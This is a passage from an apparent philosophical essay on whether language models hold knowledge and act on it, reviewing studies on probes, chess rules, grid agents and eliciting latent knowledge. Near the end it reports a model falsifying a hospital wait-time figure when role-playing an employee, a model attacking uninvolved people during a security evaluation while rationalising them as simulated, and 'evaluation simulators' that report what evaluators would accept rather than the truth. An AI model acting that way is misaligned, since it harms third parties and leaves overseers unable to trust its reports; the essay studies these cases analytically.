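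This case is difficult for Krzanowski and Lipińska, who hold that a model's outputs reflect its training data and that the steps it writes out don't show why an answer is correct. But a proof does show why a theorem is true, and this one uses a construction that a leading expert had never seen. They could still deny that the system has any beliefs. They also say that human knowledge involves understanding. But if knowing a theorem required understanding its proof, mathematicians who accepted this theorem because of the Lean certificate wouldn't know it was true.

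The same issue arises on a larger scale with the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line every five seconds for eight hours a day, reading the proof would take more than eight years. If people can know that the hypothesis is true because a computer has checked the proof, it would be odd to deny that an agent with beliefs could know it in the same way.

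Tacit knowledge fits both proofs poorly. Budding's account concerns facts that a model absorbed in training and uses to answer many different prompts. When a model first proves a theorem, it may have no stored record of the theorem for an experimenter to find and edit. Instrumental knowledge fits better. In the example about rivers, a model could do well on the exam by using a trick unrelated to rivers. It is much harder to pass a proof checker that way, because passing is nearly the same as proving the formal statement.

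Even so, a belief based on a checked proof can be true by luck. Suppose an agent makes a small mistake when it translates a conjecture into Lean. It then proves the mistranslated statement, and the checker accepts the proof. The agent concludes that the original conjecture is true, and by coincidence it is. The agent has a true belief and excellent grounds for it, but it doesn't know that the conjecture is true. To rule this out, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original one, which is far easier than reading the proof.

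A system may know something from a proof only within one conversation, as with the belief about the missing file. If someone asks the same network about the Unique Games Conjecture in a new conversation, where it has no access to the proof, it might well answer that the problem is still open.

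## Whether language models act on the information they hold

Even within one conversation, a network may contain information that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the coding agent's activations recorded that prices.csv was missing, but the agent kept issuing commands as if the file were there. That record could not explain its commands the way the café's position explains the walker's crossing. Hyman's theory treats knowledge as an ability to be guided by facts, so a record that could never guide the agent would not be its knowledge. Other theories are less strict, but information helps to explain an action only if it affects what the system does.

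### Reciting the rules of chess

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that chatbots never act on their knowledge. He accepts that, in a pragmatic sense, a chatbot knows what its answers declare, much as a textbook contains knowledge, but he denies that this declarative knowledge is the basis of the chatbot's behaviour. In the "knowledge-based systems" of earlier AI research, knowledge was the basis of behaviour because a mechanism connected them. If such a system's knowledge had been different, its behaviour would most likely have been different too.

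The main example is chess, where a chatbot can state the rules perfectly, including some that many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move in the middle of a decent game. According to Broersen, this happens because the chatbot learned to state the rules from texts about them and learned to play from records of games, and nothing connects the two.

Broersen uses a thought experiment to argue that every model trained to predict text has a disconnect between what it states and what it does. A model trained on books that misstate the rules of chess but contain only legal games would learn both patterns, so it would state false rules and play legal moves. If a model based its moves on the rules it states, Broersen argues, nobody could train a model like this. In ordinary models, statements and actions usually agree, but only because people wrote the training texts, and people do act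 on what they know. More training would hide the disconnect without removing it.

The thought experiment shows only what training can produce. Similarly, children could speak flawless English while reciting a false grammar they had learned at school, but this wouldn't show that people never act on rules they can state. Ordinary books, unlike the imagined ones, are mostly consistent, so a network could predict them well by using the same information to state a fact and to apply it. Whether a particular network does this has to be tested. When researchers edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers to differently worded prompts changed too. Smolin and Wilder could predict models' bets from the likelihoods the models reported.

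A model may also make illegal moves because it has lost track of where the pieces are, even if it knows how they move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models tend to confuse one state of a game with another and play moves that would suit a different position. People who play chess blindfold make the same sort of mistake, and nobody concludes that the rules don't guide them. The survey also describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but can't carry it out correctly. Coding agents routinely avoid this problem by having another program run the algorithm.

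Broersen concedes in a footnote that a chatbot's behaviour can be based on instructions in its prompt, but adds that these instructions create further opportunities for a disconnect. This matters more for agents than for chatbots. The coding agent received the error message and the folder listing as text in the conversation. If the listing had been different, a capable agent would have issued different commands, which is the kind of dependence Broersen is looking for. So the argument is more plausible for what a model learned in training than for what an agent finds out while it works.

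### Hazards that a probe finds and a model misses

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for unused knowledge inside a model. They collected 400 short medical cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 harmless. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, whether each case contained a hazard that required action. They counted a reply as detecting a hazard if it included a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%.

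Basu and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations to separate the hazardous cases from the harmless ones. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%. They describe the difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

But the two percentages measure different things. The 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards that it caught. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. It is the same kind of measure as the concordance in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas sensitivity also depends on the threshold for flagging a case as hazardous.

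Suppose a doctor rates the danger of each case from 0 to 100. She gives every hazardous case more than 50 and every harmless case less than 50, so her AUROC is 100%. But she raises the alarm only above 80, and half of the hazards fall between 50 and 80, so her sensitivity is 50%. Subtracting one figure from the other gives a gap of 50 points, even though her ratings completely determine what she does. The gap comes from her high threshold for raising the alarm, not from a failure to use what she knows.

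A fairer comparison uses the same measure for the probe and the model. The best probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly. The model caught 65 hazards and correctly passed 216 harmless cases, so it classified 281 of the 400 cases correctly, or 70.3%. The gap on this measure is 26 points, about half the size of the earlier one. Some of this gap comes from the list of phrases, which missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues refined how they read the replies, the model's sensitivity rose to 72.9%.

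The probe's score may also exaggerate what the model knew. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases for the study, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages, and only 12 of them were hazardous. A probe that detected only where a case came from, and called every invented case hazardous and every real one safe, would be right about 320 cases and have an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probes did better, so they must have detected something more. But a probe on the network's first layer, where little processing has happened, already had an AUROC of 96.4%, and it may have relied largely on which words appeared in the cases. The probes also learned from the physicians' labels what counted as a hazard, while the model had only a general instruction, so some of the ability to tell the cases apart may come from the probes rather than the model.

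These are examples of general problems with probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and that a powerful enough probe can exploit noise.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's answers by altering its activations. Their most successful method pushed the activations towards the pattern typical of hazards the model had detected. A strong push corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. A weaker push corrected five and spoiled five, no better than a push in a random direction. In another test, they found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and set the 20 strongest to the levels typical of detected hazards, but none of the model's answers changed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had settled on a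 clear answer in each case and merely failed to output it. They don't prove that the model made no use of the information, because the edits may have targeted the wrong place.

### Measuring the gap in a grid

Researchers can compare an agent's actions with its own apparent beliefs and preferences rather than with the right answers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* for 3,194 decisions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers also made it choose a move at each step without reasoning.

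To estimate the agent's beliefs, they used probes that gave a probability to each possible state *s*, meaning where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its preferences, they fitted a function *g* to its own moves, so that the states it tended to move into received higher values. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, the belief-action gap for an action *a* is

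R = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))],

where E is an average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. R is the value of the best available move, by the agent's estimated beliefs, minus the value of the move it made. An agent that walks into a wall because it is wrong about where it is may have no gap, since that move may be the best one by its beliefs.

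Suppose the agent might be in cell A or cell B, and consider two of its moves, with invented values.

| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Average if A is 80% likely | Average if A is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Up | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If A is 80% likely and the agent moves up, R is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2.

In the experiment, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent chose without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. However, the probes were less accurate at reading the agent's location after it had reasoned. In states that were not in their training data, they identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for a random guess among the 39 open cells. Their best guess was within one step of the right cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning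 can make an agent's actions fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

The measure may account for part of the improvement. In the table, if A becomes 50% likely, both moves have the same average value, so the gap for moving up disappears even though the agent made the same move. Less certain beliefs tend to bring the averages closer together, which shrinks R. Okcu and colleagues also report a total loss, which adds to R the value of learning the true state before choosing. That total fell less, from 0.681 to 0.582, and in states that were new to the probes it fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

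The estimates of what the agent wanted were also rough. In new states, they predicted 29.2% of the moves it made without reasoning and 45.2% of the moves it made after reasoning, while guessing would predict about 25%. When a move looks irrational given an estimate of the agent's preferences, the estimate may be wrong, as with the ancestor who walks north to an oasis.

The drop in how accurately probes could read the agent's location also does not show that the agent had lost track of it. The later probes read activations from the end of the reasoning, but the agent's preferred move had typically stopped changing about halfway through. By the end, the agent may no longer have needed its location, and it could still look back at the grid in the text.

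Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model about its surroundings. In three cases where it had moved into a wall, it correctly said, when asked separately, that this direction was blocked. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. The researchers also tracked how the model's preferred move changed as it reasoned. It switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of the model's reports about its current state remained correct. Those 66 switches therefore did not come from a mistake about those six facts.

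Altering the agent's written reasoning affected its choice much more than altering its activations. The researchers added a sentence saying that the agent's current second choice was correct. If the agent had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested one. Even at 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. Pushing its activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. This is evidence against Broersen's claim that a model's declarations never guide what it does. But the added sentence often changed the agent's choice whether or not it was true, so the experiment shows only that text guided the agent, not that facts did.

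### Ignorance, weakness and unusable information

When a system holds information but does not act on it, there are at least three possible explanations. The system may not really know it. It may know it but fail to act on it, as people sometimes do. Or researchers may have found information that the system itself cannot use, just as an oak's rings record past droughts that the oak doesn't know about.

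When a model gives the right answer only to a direct question, ignorance is a plausible explanation for its failure to use that answer elsewhere. Someone who says that a gauge reads backwards, and then takes its reading at face value, may not have understood what she said. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models saw records in which a source had reported the opposite of every result. Qwen models could say that the source was lying. But when asked separately, on the same records, which of two new options would pay, they took the source's report at face value more than 80% of the time.

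However, the models may have gained this knowledge only when they were asked the separate question. A person who has all the receipts for a holiday can work out the total if someone asks, but she may not have known it when she ordered dessert on the last night. Likewise, the models may have worked out that the source was lying when asked about its honesty, but not when asked about the options. Okcu and colleagues similarly warn that their own questions may have elicited information that played no part in the original move.

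Looking for both the knowledge and the decision in a single response avoids this problem. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1 to 9.1% of the items in a cancer-care test, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. But mentioning a step does not require believing it is right. Some models listed several acceptable treatments and then asked for more information, which looks more like caution than a failure to act on knowledge.

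Some results in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) are better described as failures to act on one's own judgement. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works in the administration office of a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on a figure below 30. When asked what Dana should do, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose to enter the true figure. When the prompt said "You are Dana", it entered 29 minutes in 20 out of 32 tries. In one out of five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often when nothing was at stake.

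However, the model could reason before it judged what Dana should do, whereas it had to act by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement. That resembles a person who acts rashly and would have done better to think. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) describes a similar effect in tasks that require outside tools. Models sometimes judged correctly that they needed a tool but failed to call it, and sometimes judged correctly that they didn't need one but called it anyway. In a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning, the first kind of mismatch was 42.6 percentage points more common than the second. In the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

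Reblitz-Richardson's results also count against Broersen's claim that the disconnect is a fundamental limit of models trained to predict text. Meta and the research institute Ai2 started with the same pretrained Llama weights but trained them further in different ways. Meta's version often acted against its own judgement, while no such gap showed up in Ai2's.

Broersen argues that chatbots differ from people who show human weakness. People who learn that they have acted against what they said will give reasons or excuses, and then change either their view or their conduct. A chatbot apologises because its developers trained it to, and often repeats the mistake. The effect of reasoning suggests that models have some way to make their actions and judgements agree. But reasoning moved OLMo-3's choices towards a written rule even when following it would have harmed someone, so the model may have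 been responding more to the rule than to its own view of what was right.

A more serious case comes from a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently acted the same way, even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. While acting, it also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated.

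If the model believed this reasoning, it acted on a bad belief and expressed a different belief when asked directly. If the reasoning was only an excuse, the model was more like a person who talks herself into doing what she knows is wrong. The behaviour alone doesn't show which description is right. Either way, the model's ability to call the act harmful did not ensure that it acted on that judgement.

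The clinical study best fits the explanation that the information was present but unusable, since a probe could separate the cases but edits based on the probes' findings rarely improved the answers. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses in reaching and keeping its conclusions, and the information available when it assesses them. A probe can show only that a system contains the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) illustrates this difference with a probe that classified statements as true or false. The internal features closest to what the probe measured often did not drive the model's behaviour. Disabling features chosen partly by how active they were changed its behaviour nearly three times as often as disabling those closest to what the probe measured.

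Probes can also miss information that a system uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. Probes could recover little about the count from certain middle-layer activations, yet replacing those activations changed the models' answers. In the grid experiment, too, the model correctly reported which neighbouring cells were walls in 15 matched states, while probes on its activations made mistakes. Neither a failed probe nor a successful one is therefore good evidence of whether a system knows something.

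Whether information counts as a model's knowledge depends on how widely it guides the model. If it affects the model's answers, plans and choices in many situations, a single failure to act on it looks like human weakness. There is little reason to call information the model's knowledge if only a researcher with a probe can get at it. Many real cases fall in between, as when information guides a model's answers to direct questions and little else.

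### Reports as actions

So far, a model's reports have mostly served as the standard for judging its other behaviour. Broersen explicitly assumes this standard and argues that chatbots cannot lie. But reporting is also behaviour, and the aims a model acquired in training can affect what it reports. A system's judgement about its own reasoning may also be less accurate than the reasoning itself. Agolli imagines an agent that soundly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A usually reliable evaluator then wrongly warns the agent that its reasoning is probably defective. The agent comes to think that its belief is unjustified, but keeps the belief. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the belief or the judgement about it is mistaken.

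Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study whether feedback can train a system to report what it believes. "Latent" facts are those that the people asking cannot observe. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the agent itself considers most likely. Formally, when an agent with observations *o* answers that a variable Y has the value *y*, its answer is honest if and only if, for every other possible value *y*′,

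Pr(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(Y = *y*′ | *o*),

where Pr is the agent's own probability. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. That suggests training agents by rewarding true answers. But developers can only reward answers that they, or some other evaluator, judge to be true. Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and labels every training example correctly. Two strategies would earn full marks:

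- Say whether the code is correct.
- Say whether the engineer would think the code is correct.

The two strategies give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first then outputs "incorrect" and the second outputs "correct". Friedl and colleagues call a system that follows the second strategy an evaluation simulator.

Their impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A related theorem covers evaluators that do make mistakes in training. If an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent capable enough to perform optimally in all circumstances will be an evaluation simulator.

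The title suggests more than the main theorem proves. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely. A real training method may favour one of two strategies that score equally well, for instance because one is simpler, and the theorem doesn't establish which it would favour. It also doesn't cover methods that use a system's internal activity as well as its answers.

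The proofs assume that the developers and the agent think in terms of the same variables, that the agent understands exactly which variable each question is about, and that it makes no mistakes about what it observes. They represent the agent's beliefs as a model of causes and effects, so they don't show that language models have beliefs. The theorem about mistakes in training also assumes that an answer affects only the reward, which isn't true of a coding agent whose report determines what the programmer does next.

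Looking inside the system might show which of the two strategies it uses, but probes have a similar problem. If researchers train a probe on code that the engineer labelled correctly, the probe might learn to detect either whether the code works or whether the engineer would approve it, because both would fit the training examples.

If a coding agent were an evaluation simulator, its false report that some code works would not show that it didn't know about the bug. The report could still be reasoned action, guided by what the agent knows about the engineer. If the same agent later had to use that code in its own task and carefully avoided the broken function, that choice would be better evidence of what it knows about the code than its report was.
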